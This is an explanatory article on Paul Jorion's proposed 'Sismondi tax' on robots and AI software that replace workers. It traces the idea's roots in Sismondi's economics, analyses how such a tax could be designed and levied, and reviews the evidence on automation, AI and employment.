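# Paul Jorion's Sismondi tax on machines that replace workers

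## Who Jorion is, and what he takes from Sismondi

The Sismondi tax ("taxe Sismondi" in French) is a levy that the Belgian anthropologist and economist Paul Jorion proposes on the work of machines, robots and software that replace people. He would use the proceeds to make essentials such as housing, food and local transport free for everyone. Jorion set out the plan in a 2017 book published with a Belgian socialist health insurer, and proposed it again in 2024 for jobs threatened by AI. The tax is named after Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi (1773–1842), a Genevan economist and historian who asked, early in the industrial age, what happens to workers when a new machine replaces them.

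Jorion was born in Brussels in 1946, studied under the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss and wrote an early book on the fishermen of Houat, a Breton island. He came to AI indirectly. In *Paul Jorion* (2024), an interview with the Belgian business daily L'Écho, he recalled that the director of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, rang him in 1987 to put right what the director called a scandal, Jorion's years on a blacklist. Jorion then got a post in a Paris computing laboratory. At a conference in Bordeaux, an Englishman recruited him for the AI team that British Telecom was setting up. There he built Anella, a program that stored its knowledge as a network of associations and could learn. The army funded the work until 1990, when the money stopped with the end of the Cold War. Jorion has also worked in banking, for a time as a trader, and he became known through finance. His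 publisher Textuel credits him with predicting the subprime crisis in a 2007 book on American capitalism. In June 2022 he co-founded Pribor, a three-person start-up in Paris that has rebuilt Anella with modern tools.

### Why anyone would tax a robot

A robot tax is any tax or social charge on the use of machines or software in place of human workers. The usual reason for wanting one is fiscal. France and Belgium fund much of their welfare states through social contributions, which employers and employees pay on wages to cover pensions, health care and unemployment benefits. Employers don't pay wages to machines, so nobody pays contributions on the work machines do.

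Suppose a firm employs a clerk on €3,000 a month, and together they pay €1,200 a month in contributions on that wage (the figures are invented). If software takes over the job, the welfare funds lose the €1,200, and if the clerk finds no other work, one of the funds also starts paying benefit. The firm's profit rises, but the state usually taxes profit at a different rate and through a different channel, and a large company may manage to book it abroad. Bruegel (2021), a Brussels think tank on economic policy, argued that governments have worked hard to stop firms shifting profits to low-tax countries and should look equally hard at how big firms exploit the gap between the taxation of workers and that of capital improvements.

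*Les enjeux d'une taxe sur les robots* (2019), a working paper from the secretariat of France's pensions advisory council, the Conseil d'orientation des retraites, opens with the fear that robots able to replace humans will cause mass unemployment and so reduce revenue from social levies. The secretariat attributes this fear to "some" people and does not adopt it as a forecast.

The best-known advocate of a robot tax is Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. According to Bruegel's *Taxing robots?* (2017), he reasoned that since the state taxes a worker's income, it seems logical to tax a robot that does the same job at a similar level. Some of the money might come from the profits from saving on labour, and some from a direct tax on the robot. Jorion's formula of the same year is very similar.

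The evidence on whether automation reduces public revenue is mixed. In *Automation and Taxation*, Hötte and colleagues (2021) split the tax revenues of 19 EU countries between 1995 and 2016 into taxes on labour, capital and sales, and examined how they changed as robots and information technology spread. Before 2008, more robots meant lower incomes for labour and capital and lower tax revenue. With information technology, employment fell, but wages and total labour income rose, and the tax burden shifted from capital towards labour. After 2008, they found no effect on taxation from either technology. So the public accounts can lose the clerk's €1,200 and recover it elsewhere if the people still in work earn more. However, the data end well before generative AI, so they cannot show what happens when software takes over office work on a large scale.

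Employers have long asked for lower social contributions on wages so that they can hire. In his 2017 book, *Vers un nouveau monde* ("Towards a new world"), Jorion replies that the cuts have not produced the promised jobs, because robots and software do more and more of the work, and that the savings have gone to dividends and bonuses. He therefore wants to put a charge on machines and has little interest in cutting the charges on wages. The missing jobs are limited evidence that automation is the cause, however, since such cuts can disappoint for other reasons, including weak demand.

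### What Sismondi thought about machines

Sismondi at first supported the kind of economics he later criticised. He learned banking in Lyon, went with his family to England during the revolutionary years, and in 1803 published a treatise on commercial wealth that Halévy (1933), in *Sismondi*, dismissed as an unoriginal popularisation of Adam Smith. The slump after 1815 helped to change his mind. In *Political Economy*, an encyclopedia article from that decade, he defined his subject as the study of how the greatest number of people in a state can share in the highest degree of physical happiness, so far as that depends on government. By that definition, a machine that adds to a nation's wealth might still not serve the aim of political economy if too few people share in that wealth.

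In his passage on invention, Sismondi illustrated this with the stocking frame, a knitting machine that let one man do the work of a hundred. He considered the original machine harmless because the market grew with it, as new countries took up European dress and stockings, once a luxury, reached the poorest classes. He then imagined a second hundredfold saving in labor in his own day, when everyone who wanted stockings already had them. The number of buyers would stay about the same while the number of makers fell, and he called such a discovery "a national misfortune".

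Sismondi makes the argument more fully in his main economic work, *Nouveaux principes d'économie politique* (1819), whose seventh book deals with population and has a chapter on the people whom machines make superfluous. Lenin quoted him at length in *A Characterisation of Economic Romanticism* (1897), an attack on Sismondi and his Russian admirers. In one passage Lenin took from the first volume, a manufacturer brings in a new machine, his competitors copy it, and all of them dismiss workers in proportion to how much the machine adds to the power of labour. If consumption stays the same and a tenth of the workers can now do the work, the group as a whole loses nine tenths of its income and buys nine tenths less of everything. Wages are a large part of national income, so the shops and workshops that sold to these families lose trade too, and the whole country consumes less the following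 year.

This result assumes, as Sismondi stated, that the nation has no foreign trade and that consumption does not change. If either assumption is false, the result may not hold. For example, if the machine makes cloth cheaper and people at home or abroad buy ten times as much of it, every weaver keeps his job, which is roughly what Sismondi believed had happened with the first stocking frames. Sismondi also left out what the manufacturer does with the wages he saves. Economists such as Jean-Baptiste Say and David Ricardo did not share his doubt that markets would return to full employment. Sismondi accepted that some kind of balance returns in the long run, but objected that people suffer frightfully in the meantime.

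Sismondi did not oppose machinery itself. Hobson, in *Functional socialism*, quoted him as insisting that the real calamity was the unjust distribution of what machines produced, not the perfection of the machines. Ephrucy, a Russian admirer of Sismondi and an opponent of Lenin, defended him on the same ground, that machines hurt workers only because of the economic system into which they are introduced. Lenin agreed that this was Sismondi's view but attacked the conclusions Sismondi drew from it. Gillard (2011), in *Sismondi et la question du progrès*, presents him as an economist who wanted to know how the gains and losses from new machines were divided between social classes before he joined in the enthusiasm for industry.

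Jorion's view of automation is much the same. In *Vers un nouveau monde* he calls it a blessing in itself that automata have replaced workers on assembly lines, and he welcomes robot-assisted surgery and the fall in diagnostic errors that learning databases make possible. He objects that an elite keeps the gains. He also makes the argument about demand, though he may not have had Sismondi in mind. In his preface to *Fuck work!*, the French edition of a book by the American writer James Livingston, he says that consumers no longer have the buying power to justify investing more capital in the economy, so companies pay out dividends and bonuses and buy back their own shares.

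### Did Sismondi propose the tax?

Jorion attributes the tax itself to Sismondi. In *Vers un nouveau monde*, he writes that robots replace us and earn considerable sums for investors and managers, so it would be normal to tax their work in the same way as ours, "as the Swiss philosopher Jean Charles de Sismondi already advocated" early in the nineteenth century. He gives no quotation or reference with this sentence.

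Sismondi's own writing gives it little support. In the passages on machines that Lenin and Hobson quoted, he describes a loss and blames it on the way society shares out the product. He proposes no levy on machines there, and no pension for the people they displace. He also treated taxation and population separately, in the sixth and seventh books of the English translation, *New Principles of Political Economy* (1990). He did favour progressive taxation, but that taxes people according to their means, regardless of whether a person or a machine did the work.

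Above all, he wanted the state to respond to machines by shortening the working day. He observed that machinery had lengthened it, though one would have expected the opposite. He reasoned that shorter hours would not lower workers' incomes, because working families already received only what they needed to live on and would still have to receive that much. Shorter hours would also limit production, and so reduce the gluts that ended in crises.

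Sismondi's second remedy is closer to Jorion's. He argued that employers should support the people they hired through sickness, old age and slack seasons, instead of leaving them to public charity. An employer who had to support his workers anyway would think harder before replacing them. Like the Sismondi tax, this makes the person who gains from the machine pay for the person who loses by it. But Sismondi's duty covers only an employer's own workers, the state collects nothing, and nobody has to work out what a machine earns. A modern reader would call it employer liability or social insurance.

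Jorion shares Sismondi's diagnosis and the broad principle that the gains from machinery should reach the people it displaces. But he points to no text in which Sismondi asks for a tax on the work of machines, and when Sismondi discusses machines, he asks for other things. This evidence suggests that the tax is Jorion's own idea, and that he named it after Sismondi as a tribute.

Jorion has little faith in the remedy that Sismondi did press. In the preface to Livingston's book, he doubts that a shorter working week can absorb the work that machines take over, because hours are not interchangeable between occupations. He argues that it makes no sense to limit an AI programmer to twenty hours when everyone wants her skills, and that if a storekeeper's hours can safely be halved, a robot can already do the whole job. *Vers un nouveau monde* is a little more favorable to the idea and suggests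 dividing the remaining working time between the generations, but as a way of easing despair among the young and the old. Jorion relies on the tax for funding.

### The name and its changing meaning

The earliest text found that uses the name "taxe Sismondi" is *Vers un nouveau monde*, from 2017. Jorion had already been writing on economics for the general public for a decade, so he may well have used the name earlier. Around the same time, he also wrote about a "taxe robots" in connection with the European Parliament's report on civil law rules for robotics.

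Even within the book, the phrase has two meanings. The first comes from an argument about accounting. Companies treat wages as a cost to minimize, and dividends and bonuses as shares of profit to maximize. Jorion thinks this is arbitrary. Workers, investors and managers all advance something the product could not exist without, so the same logic should determine what each gets back. He concludes that a worker replaced by a machine should benefit from that machine's future productivity, "on the principle of a 'Sismondi tax'". In this sense the tax is a personal claim, a return owed to displaced workers for what they put into the firm.

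In the next chapter, Jorion writes that everybody has a claim, because all of us have contributed to the progress that made the robots possible, and that the tax should therefore secure a decent life for all. A shop assistant who loses her job to a self-service till has a strong case under the first argument, but under the second her case is no better than that of a neighbour who has never worked in a shop. Jorion did not choose between the two arguments in 2017, and left open whether the money from each machine should go to the worker it replaced or into a common fund.

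In March 2024, Jorion told L'Écho that the tax should fall on "the wealth created by the machine" and pay for essentials for the entire population. He no longer mentioned a share for the replaced worker. He also said less about the tax's origin, describing it only as "named after the Swiss philosopher and economist".

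## How the tax would work, and what makes it hard to levy

Jorion makes his fullest case for the tax in a four-page chapter of *Vers un nouveau monde*. He predicts that robots and software will soon replace us in manual and intellectual work, in both public bodies and private firms, and argues that politicians are wrong to treat the loss of jobs as temporary. He combines this with the two claims described above, that everyone contributed to the machines and that an elite keeps the gains, and concludes that the state should tax the machines' work as it taxes ours. He adds that people without prospects may otherwise revolt and destroy what remains of the common good.

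The forecast of job losses is shaky. The economist Uwe Thuemmel reviewed the evidence on factory robots in *The Taxation of Robots* (2019), a collection of essays by Durán-Cabré, Daubanes and colleagues. In the United States, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.37%. The overall effect was small because American firms had only 1.65 robots per thousand workers in 2016, up from 0.36 in 1993. In Germany, robots eliminated factory jobs, but hiring in business services offset the losses. These findings predate generative AI and are a poor guide to how software will affect office work. Jorion's fairness argument could still hold if machines replaced fewer workers than forecast. But if they replaced one worker in ten, the tax would have a much smaller base to pay for free essentials.

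The point about shared progress supports a broader tax than the one Jorion proposes. Public schools and universities also helped to produce vaccines and search engines, which earn money for their owners without necessarily replacing anyone. If a common contribution justifies a tax, it justifies one on those profits too. Jorion's reason for taxing only machines that replace people therefore has to come from the comparison with the worker, whose pay the state taxes.

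### What Jorion proposes

Jorion would tax machines, robots and software on "the same schedule" as the humans they replace. His French word, *barème*, means a table of rates, such as income tax brackets. Earlier in the chapter, however, he describes a levy on the value added by the machine's work.

The money could go from each machine to the worker it replaced, or into a solidarity fund open to all workers who have lost out to technology. Neither quite fits the purpose Jorion gives at the end of the chapter, which is to provide free essentials for everyone. Paying workers individually would also require rules about when payments end. Suppose a firm replaces a 30-year-old clerk with a program, then replaces the program with a better one four years later. Jorion does not explain whether she would receive anything from the tax on the second program, or whether her payments would end when she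 found another job.

He wants European governments to agree on a common approach before individual countries bring in taxes that contradict each other.

### "Same schedule" and "value added" give different bills

A firm's value added is what its output sells for, minus the cost of the goods and services it buys from other firms. Both wages and profit come out of value added, so a tax on it has a larger base than a tax on the wage a human would have earned, which tax lawyers call an imputed wage.

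Suppose, using invented figures, that four clerks each earn €40,000 a year and together produce €200,000 of value added. Software then takes over all their work and produces the same value added. The combined rate of tax and social contributions is 45%. If Jorion's tax is levied on the imputed wages of €160,000, the firm owes €72,000 a year, the same as the state collected on the clerks. If it is levied on value added, the firm owes €90,000, so the software is taxed more heavily than the clerks were. The extra €18,000 falls on the €40,000 that was left after wages when the clerks did the work, and the state already taxes profit separately.

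A progressive schedule creates another problem, because it depends on how many people the software counts as. Take a schedule of 30% on the first €40,000 a person earns and 55% on anything above that:

| | Imputed wages (€160,000) | Value added (€200,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rate of 45% | €72,000 | €90,000 |
| Progressive, software counts as four people | €48,000 | €70,000 |
| Progressive, software counts as one person | €78,000 | €100,000 |

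The highest bill is more than twice the lowest, though the program and its work are the same. Counting the program as four people matches what the clerks paid and seems the natural choice when they leave. Two years later, though, the program may do the work of ten people, or the firm may have merged it with its accounting system, and there would no longer be a basis for counting it as four. Under this schedule, a firm would always want its software counted as more people.

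### Which machine earned the money?

Jorion argues that we can see the gain in productivity from a machine while it works beside a person. Once the machine replaces the person, he says, the gain becomes "invisible" because the machine's value added disappears into overall statistics.

This is only half right, because anyone who reads the accounts can see the gain. Suppose the four clerks belonged to an office of ten, each working 1,600 hours a year, and the office produces €500,000 of value added both before and after the change. Value added per hour worked rises from €31.25 to about €52, because the same output now takes 9,600 hours instead of 16,000. If the software replaced all ten clerks, the office would have no hours to divide by, but output per hour would still rise in the country as a whole.

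The accounts do not show what earned the extra €21 an hour. The billing program needs a database, a network and six people who deal with the cases it cannot handle. Neither the program nor the database is of any use without the other, so either could be credited with the full €200,000. The firm could compare its results before and after the change, but that comparison loses its meaning as prices, products and staff change.

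An imputed wage avoids this difficulty, since the tax office needs to know only what the clerks earned. It is the first model listed by Xavier Oberson, a tax lawyer at the University of Geneva who has argued for taxing robots since 2016. In his slides *Taxer l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), he suggests charging income or profit tax, and social contributions, on the income attributable to the AI's activity. He has compared this with the Swiss tax on homeowners, who pay income tax on the rent they would have paid for their own home. An assessor can look up rents for similar homes nearby, but to impute wages, the assessor also has to decide how many workers the software counts as. There may be no sensible number for a program that answers a million questions a day, many of which no firm would have paid a person to answer.

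### Definitions, new firms and foreign servers

The state must also decide which machines to tax. Thuemmel warned in his essay for Durán-Cabré and colleagues that any line between robots and other machinery would be somewhat arbitrary and would distort what firms buy. Oberson would base the distinction on autonomy, meaning a system's ability to process, plan and act on its own. He argues in *Taxing artificial intelligence*, an article for CDBF, a Geneva centre for banking and financial law, that it does not matter whether the AI is in a computer, a network or an industrial robot.

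That test picks out the wrong machines for Jorion's purpose. A self-service till does no planning but replaces cashiers, while a highly autonomous program may do work that nobody did before. Jorion's own list of machines, robots and software would cover the till, but also an ordinary spreadsheet. He groups AI software with capital such as robots and computing hardware, whereas *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calls for a careful distinction between them.

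New firms are a greater difficulty. A bank that dismisses four clerks leaves a record of their jobs and pay. An online bank that used the software from its first day has dismissed nobody. If the tax on each machine goes to the worker it replaced, the online bank owes nothing and can undercut the older one, so the tax favours firms that never employed clerks. A firm that doubles its business without hiring would also owe nothing on the added business.

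Oberson lists an automation tax based on the ratio of human employees to turnover or net profit, which would cover the new bank. It doesn't require a history of dismissals or a definition of a robot. But a commodity trader with a dozen staff and enormous sales would pay heavily even if he did all his trading by telephone, and a firm that moved its clerks to an outside contractor would look automated. A presumptive tax, which charges a standard amount instead of measuring the machine's contribution, is even simpler but less accurate. Another option is to limit the tax deductions firms can claim for automation, as South Korea has done. This raises the cost of automation without requiring anyone to calculate what a machine earns, but it brings in money only while firms keep investing.

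The other designs on the list do not tax a machine like a worker. Some tax particular objects, such as drones or driverless cars, and Geneva has had a draft tax on self-service tills. A Pigouvian tax would charge firms for the harm that dismissals cause to others. Value added tax could apply to services that AI helps to produce. Oberson also foresees taxing AI systems themselves, once the law recognises that they can hold assets and pay tax. He compares this to how states came to tax companies as separate legal persons.

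Firms can also move the taxable activity abroad. Suppose the firm with the four clerks rents its software from a supplier outside Europe for €50,000 a year instead of owning it. The fee is a bought-in service, so the firm's value added falls to €150,000 and Jorion's 45% levy falls from €90,000 to €67,500. The tax on imputed wages stays at €72,000. Jorion's answer is European coordination, which would stop member states from competing with one another but would not cover the supplier.

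For this reason some economists prefer to tax use. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites research that aggressive profit shifting and transfers of intellectual property weaken corporate income taxes, which is a reason to tax activity instead. One option is a tax on tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. *Position* (2026) argues for such a tax and rates it as easy to audit and a low risk to innovation. Auditing would be harder if a firm ran a model on its own computers, because only the firm could count the tokens. Oberson adds that any of these taxes would have to comply with tax treaties, World Trade Organization rules and EU law.

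### The gap between taxes on labour and on machines

The worked example overstates the state's loss. When a firm stops paying €160,000 in wages, some or all of the money becomes profit, which the state still taxes, though at a lower rate. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimated that EU countries together collected 37.0% of labour income and 19.6% of capital income in tax in 2023. The rates were 40.3% and 24.8% in Belgium, and 39.0% and 27.4% in France.

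At the Belgian rates, the state loses 15.5% of the €160,000, or €24,800, if the entire saving becomes taxable profit in Belgium. In France it loses €18,560. If the aim were only to tax the machine and the clerks equally, the tax would recover that much. A Sismondi tax of €72,000 on top of the existing taxes on profit would tax the same income twice, a risk Oberson lists among the problems to be solved. Jorion does not mention the taxes that machine owners already pay.

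Economists disagree about whether governments need the money. Daubanes and Yanni, in their essay for Durán-Cabré and colleagues, reject the argument from lost revenue. Robots receive only part of what they produce, so total pay rises along with output, and tax revenue rises too. This assumes that labour keeps a stable share of income. Bastani and colleagues drop that assumption. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in private firms and 2.5% in public services, at an initial saving of 20% on each task. The EU economy grows by 12%, and tax revenue grows as well, but more slowly than the economy. Labour's share of value added falls by about 4.52 percentage points, and since the state collects 17.4 percentage points less on capital than on labour, revenue falls by:

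0.174 × 4.52 ≈ 0.79% of value added

If public services expand with demand, the deficit widens by 0.87% of value added in total, by 0.81% in Belgium and by 0.59% in France. If governments hold services at their present level, the EU deficit shrinks by 1.54%, because the economy grows faster than services such as hospitals and schools. The case for new revenue therefore depends on how much people want from the state as they grow richer. Jorion wants the state to provide far more, so he has a stronger case for new revenue than a government content with its present services.

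The model's results also qualify his complaint that owners keep the gains. Wages rise by 2.8% if firms can bring in as much capital as they want, and fall by 9.4% if the capital stock is fixed. Labour's share falls in both cases. But the model has no unemployment, and its scenarios are not forecasts.

The historical evidence does not strongly support either side. Hötte and colleagues also found that, in the industries most open to automation, more robots went with fewer jobs but higher wages, and the total wage bill did not change significantly. Average tax rates on labour and capital stayed roughly constant in most European countries over the last decade of their data, so they did not find that tax systems had tilted further towards capital.

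If the problem is the gap in rates, the simplest remedy is to tax all capital income more heavily. Oberson lists this among his alternatives, along with a higher tax on company profits. Nobody would have to decide what counts as a robot, but the tax would also fall on machines that replace no one, and governments may fear that capital will leave.

### How high would economists set the tax?

Economists have long had a general objection to taxing machines. In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax goods that firms use to make other goods. Such taxes push firms into wasteful methods, and the government does better to let them produce efficiently and then redistribute income. The result holds only if the government can tax different kinds of workers at different rates, which real governments cannot fully do.

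*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers, such as clerks, and make non-routine workers, such as engineers, more productive. The government can see what people earn but not which kind of worker they are. If it gives generous support to poorly paid clerks, an engineer can cut her hours, earn what a clerk earns and collect the same support. A robot tax narrows the gap between their wages, which makes this less attractive and lets the government support clerks more generously.

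A 2020 revision of the paper puts the best tax on robots in the American economy at 5.1% of their price in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the second decade and 0.6% in the third. The tax then falls to zero because the workers who could not retrain have retired and younger people have chosen other occupations. If robots get cheaper as fast as computers once did, the tax starts at 5.7% and is almost zero by the second decade. These numbers depend heavily on the model. According to Thuemmel, simulations in an earlier version produced taxes of more than 30%.

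Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning of MIT relied less on assumptions about how machines work and more on measured changes in wages at different income levels. Dizikes (2022) reported in *Should we tax robots?* that they arrived at a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Werning said people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The rate could fall as robots spread, because each additional robot may then do less to widen inequality.

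Thuemmel estimated the optimal robot tax at about 1% of the value of the robot stock, with a gain of around $20 per person a year. In the published version, *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), he found that governments should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they are cheap. But a separate rate for robots adds almost nothing to the benefit of adjusting the income tax.

These percentages apply to what the machine is worth, whereas Jorion's tax applies to what it earns or saves. If the software in the example is worth €300,000, a 3.7% tax comes to €11,100, against €72,000 or €90,000 a year under his plan. The economists also look for the tax that best reduces inequality alongside an income tax, and they count every machine a firm decides not to buy as a loss, while Jorion wants to raise money to provide essentials. Even so, a tax several times higher than these estimates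 would probably discourage much of the automation that he welcomes and wants to tax.

Newer papers disagree about whether such a tax is worthwhile. Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, concluded that the best robot tax is zero, because the long-run harm from discouraging investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution. When machines can very easily replace unskilled workers, they would raise the tax on consumption and give the proceeds to the people displaced. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) is more favourable to Jorion's proposal. It finds that taxing AI becomes optimal once office workers start to consider moving to manual jobs, which could happen soon. This is the reverse of the older model, where young people avoided robots by training for non-routine work.

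Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider machines that can do virtually all economically valuable work, which is close to Jorion's forecast. Such machines could gradually erode the state's revenue from wages and human consumption, so a higher consumption tax might not be enough either. *Future tax policy*, a shorter article by Korinek and his co-author, distinguishes AI services sold to final users from AI that firms use in production. The clerks' software is in the second group, and taxing it raises the cost of producing everything the firm sells. Korinek holds an unpaid advisory position at the AI company Anthropic.

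## The case renewed for AI, and the plan for free essentials

Jorion proposed the tax again on 5 March 2024, the day before his book *L'avènement de la singularité* ("The advent of the singularity") came out. L'Écho had asked him what to do about white-collar jobs, which AI seemed most likely to downgrade. He agreed that "intellectual workers and creators" were most at risk and said the time for the tax had come. His argument was the same as in 2017, when he had expected machines to take over both manual and intellectual work, but he now put more emphasis on office workers. He also said that making essentials free would cost less than a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whatever their means or work. He cited a British study, without naming it, that put the cost at "three times less".

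The book dates the singularity to 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Jorion told L'Écho that the singularity is the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence because it can program itself. In *With AI, we have invented a machine that is more intelligent* (Ribot, 2024), an interview for the French regional press, he defined it slightly differently, as the moment when people lose control of technology, which then develops on its own. The date fits neither definition well, because GPT-4 did not design its own successor. In both interviews Jorion pointed to AlphaGo Zero (he called it AlphaZero, the name of a later program), which learned the board game Go from the rules alone and beat AlphaGo, which had studied human games, by 100 games to 0. But few jobs have the fixed rules or clear winner that Go has.

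Jorion welcomed the event all the same. He told Ribot that he had been very pessimistic but that, when GPT-4 appeared, he said to himself "the cavalry has arrived". He expects AI to help with global warming, scarce resources and drug discovery, and he found the gloom of AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton a little sad. He wants the machines to keep improving and the public to get a share of their earnings. However, a government can tax a machine's earnings only while someone it can bill controls them. If technology really had escaped human control, the tax would probably fail, and Jorion does not discuss this problem in either interview.

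The L'Écho interview is the latest text found in which Jorion argues for the tax. He has since written on his blog about GENESIS, an AI project of his own.

### Is work disappearing for good?

Recent American figures give Jorion's premise some support. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported on a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The researchers projected the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there are about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

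The missing workers were mostly never hired, rather than laid off. A tax on machines that replace people could miss these jobs, just as it could miss the online bank that never employed clerks.

The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates are higher and firms that hired heavily during the pandemic have been shrinking. The size of the gap also depends on which years count as normal. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, used 2015 to 2019, when white-collar employment grew by 1.9% a year, and estimated a shortfall of roughly 3 million jobs.

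Comparisons between occupations are better evidence than a trend line, because a rise in interest rates also affects many jobs that AI cannot do. The French Treasury note *L'intelligence artificielle, quels effets sur l'emploi ?* (Chopard, Cotet and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers score each occupation by how much of its work AI could do or speed up, then compare employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

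Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors used American payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Polytechnique Insights' *AI and the workplace* reports that these workers' employment fell by 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, and that employment of young software developers fell by 20%. Chopard and colleagues cite a 16% fall for the same age group, but this figure is relative to other workers rather than to the exposed workers' own starting level.

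By contrast, *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Washington think tank EPI, reports job growth in the occupations that young American graduates tend to enter. Results also depend on how exposure to AI is scored. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, whose work the Treasury note reproduces, analysed American unemployment using several exposure scores. Only two showed a statistically significant rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

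Chopard and colleagues list five recent estimates of AI's effect on total employment. Three show no effect, one shows a fall in the United Kingdom, and one shows either no effect or a small rise in Europe. They conclude that nobody can yet identify a clear effect. Only about 20% of EU firms had adopted AI in 2025, and the firms that adopt it tend to grow and hire. Employers also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. In one survey of American business leaders, 59% admitted citing AI to explain hiring freezes.

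In France, too, employment has weakened among young people in computing. Employment in computer services fell by 3.0% between the last quarters of 2023 and 2025. Losses among workers under 30 lowered it by 3.8 points, partly offset by small gains among older workers. Unemployment among 15- to 24-year-olds rose from 19.1% to 21.1% in the year to early 2026. Chopard and colleagues do not blame AI for this, since the economy was weakening and young people often have temporary contracts. They also cite an estimate by Arquié and co-authors that generative AI could currently automate 3.8% of the content of French work, and up to 16.3% within two to five years. Verdugo (2025), in *L'IA et l'emploi*, expects the falling birth rate to cause serious hiring shortages in the coming decades, and considers this more likely than the end of work.

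Belgian evidence is thinner. IWEPS's *L'IA va-t-elle générer des « jobs à la con » ?* (2026), from Wallonia's public institute for statistics and forecasting, considers whether new jobs of little productive value could absorb most of AI's productivity gains. The idea comes from the anthropologist David Graeber, who called such work "bullshit jobs". If these jobs do absorb the gains, people will stay employed but there will be little new wealth for Jorion's tax to draw on.

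AI may also hold down pay without replacing workers. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the asset manager Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) drew on records of how people use the AI model Claude to sort 321 American occupations by exposure to AI. In the most exposed occupations, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid quarter lost the most, while top earners showed no significant change. They estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. A Sismondi tax would collect nothing on that lost income, because AI has replaced nobody.

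### Why wages rose before, and when they might not

Economists usually answer forecasts like Jorion's with historical evidence. Chopard and colleagues cite a review of four decades of research, which concluded that new technology had created more jobs than it destroyed, and an estimate that 60% of workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Productivity gains went with higher real incomes, no lasting fall in employment, and shorter working hours, which were Sismondi's own remedy.

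This happened because machines took over some tasks and left others to people. An accountant with a spreadsheet completes more accounts in an hour, so her hour is worth more to a client. If the price of accounts falls, clients also buy more of them or spend the savings on something else, which somebody has to produce.

The argument holds only if there is still some work that people do better or more cheaply than machines. If software and robots could do everything a person can for the equivalent of €4 an hour, no firm would pay a person more than that, however much the economy grew, and the wage would fall further each time computing got cheaper. Owners of machines would get richer, but people with only their labour to sell would not. Jorion's belief in the singularity implies something close to this. Chopard and colleagues think replacement on this scale is possible, particularly if AI that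 carries out long sequences of tasks by itself becomes common, but they consider the historical pattern a better guide.

Their evidence mostly describes AI as an occasional assistant, so it only weakly challenges Jorion's forecast for the more capable systems that followed. It does count against his 2017 statement that the disappearance of work was already under way and inescapable. Even if the long-run effects are benign, the transition can include a bad decade. In one simulation they cite, French workers moved into new jobs so slowly after a mass adoption of robots that the delay cancelled 40% of the economic benefit.

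Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, also takes the threat seriously but would spend the money differently. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. He argues that full employment gives workers the power to demand better pay, while compensation for lost jobs does not. Jorion believes paid work cannot be preserved for most people and wants to make it less necessary.

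### Free essentials instead of cash

In the 2017 book, Jorion lists seven essentials: food, housing, clothing, health care, education, transport and connectivity. He wants to separate the necessary from the superfluous and run them as two economic systems, one free and the other commercial. He takes the idea from Robespierre, who argued in a 1792 speech that whatever people need to stay alive is the common property of society, and that only the surplus can belong to individuals.

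Jorion grants that a basic income would spare people on benefits the shame of claiming and the suspicion of fraud. But he objects to paying people who do not need the money, and thinks many would spend it on useless things that harm the planet. Providing free essentials also avoids the criticism that recipients will spend their allowance on alcohol, since alcohol is not included. However, his objection to paying the rich also applies to his own plan if they get free groceries too.

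His main objection is that landlords would capture the cash by raising rents, and employers by cutting wages, perhaps to a symbolic euro a month. He supports this with two unsourced stories.

In the first, French small-boat fishermen asked for a guaranteed minimum price so that they would never return from the auction with nothing. They got it, but buyers then lowered their offers to the minimum, and prices mostly stayed there. Jorion knew fishing communities well from his fieldwork, and the story is plausible for a port with a few buyers who know each other, because they can all settle on the minimum. Where buyers compete, one who offers only the minimum for good fish will lose it to a higher bidder.

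It is also a poor parallel to basic income. A fisherman who refuses a bad offer is left with fish that rot, but a worker keeps her basic income whether or not she takes the job. If she turns down a wage of one euro, she loses only that euro. Jorion's worry applies better to a wage subsidy that the state pays only to people in low-paid jobs.

The second story is about the United States in 2009. He writes that young households received $4,000 towards buying a home and that house prices immediately rose by the same amount. The figure is doubtful, since the main federal scheme that year was a tax credit of up to $8,000 for first-time buyers. House prices were also still unsettled after the crash, so a rise would not by itself show that sellers had taken the money. Still, a subsidy like this can raise prices, because buyers can spend it only on a house and builders cannot add many houses in a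 month.

The harder it is to supply more of a good, the more of a cash payment its sellers can capture by raising prices. Suppose eleven families want the ten flats in a street, and the state gives each family €500 a month. The landlords can raise the rent by up to €500 and still fill every flat, and one family still goes without. A baker who raised his prices would lose customers to other bakers. Jorion's objection to cash is therefore strong for housing in crowded cities but weak for bread.

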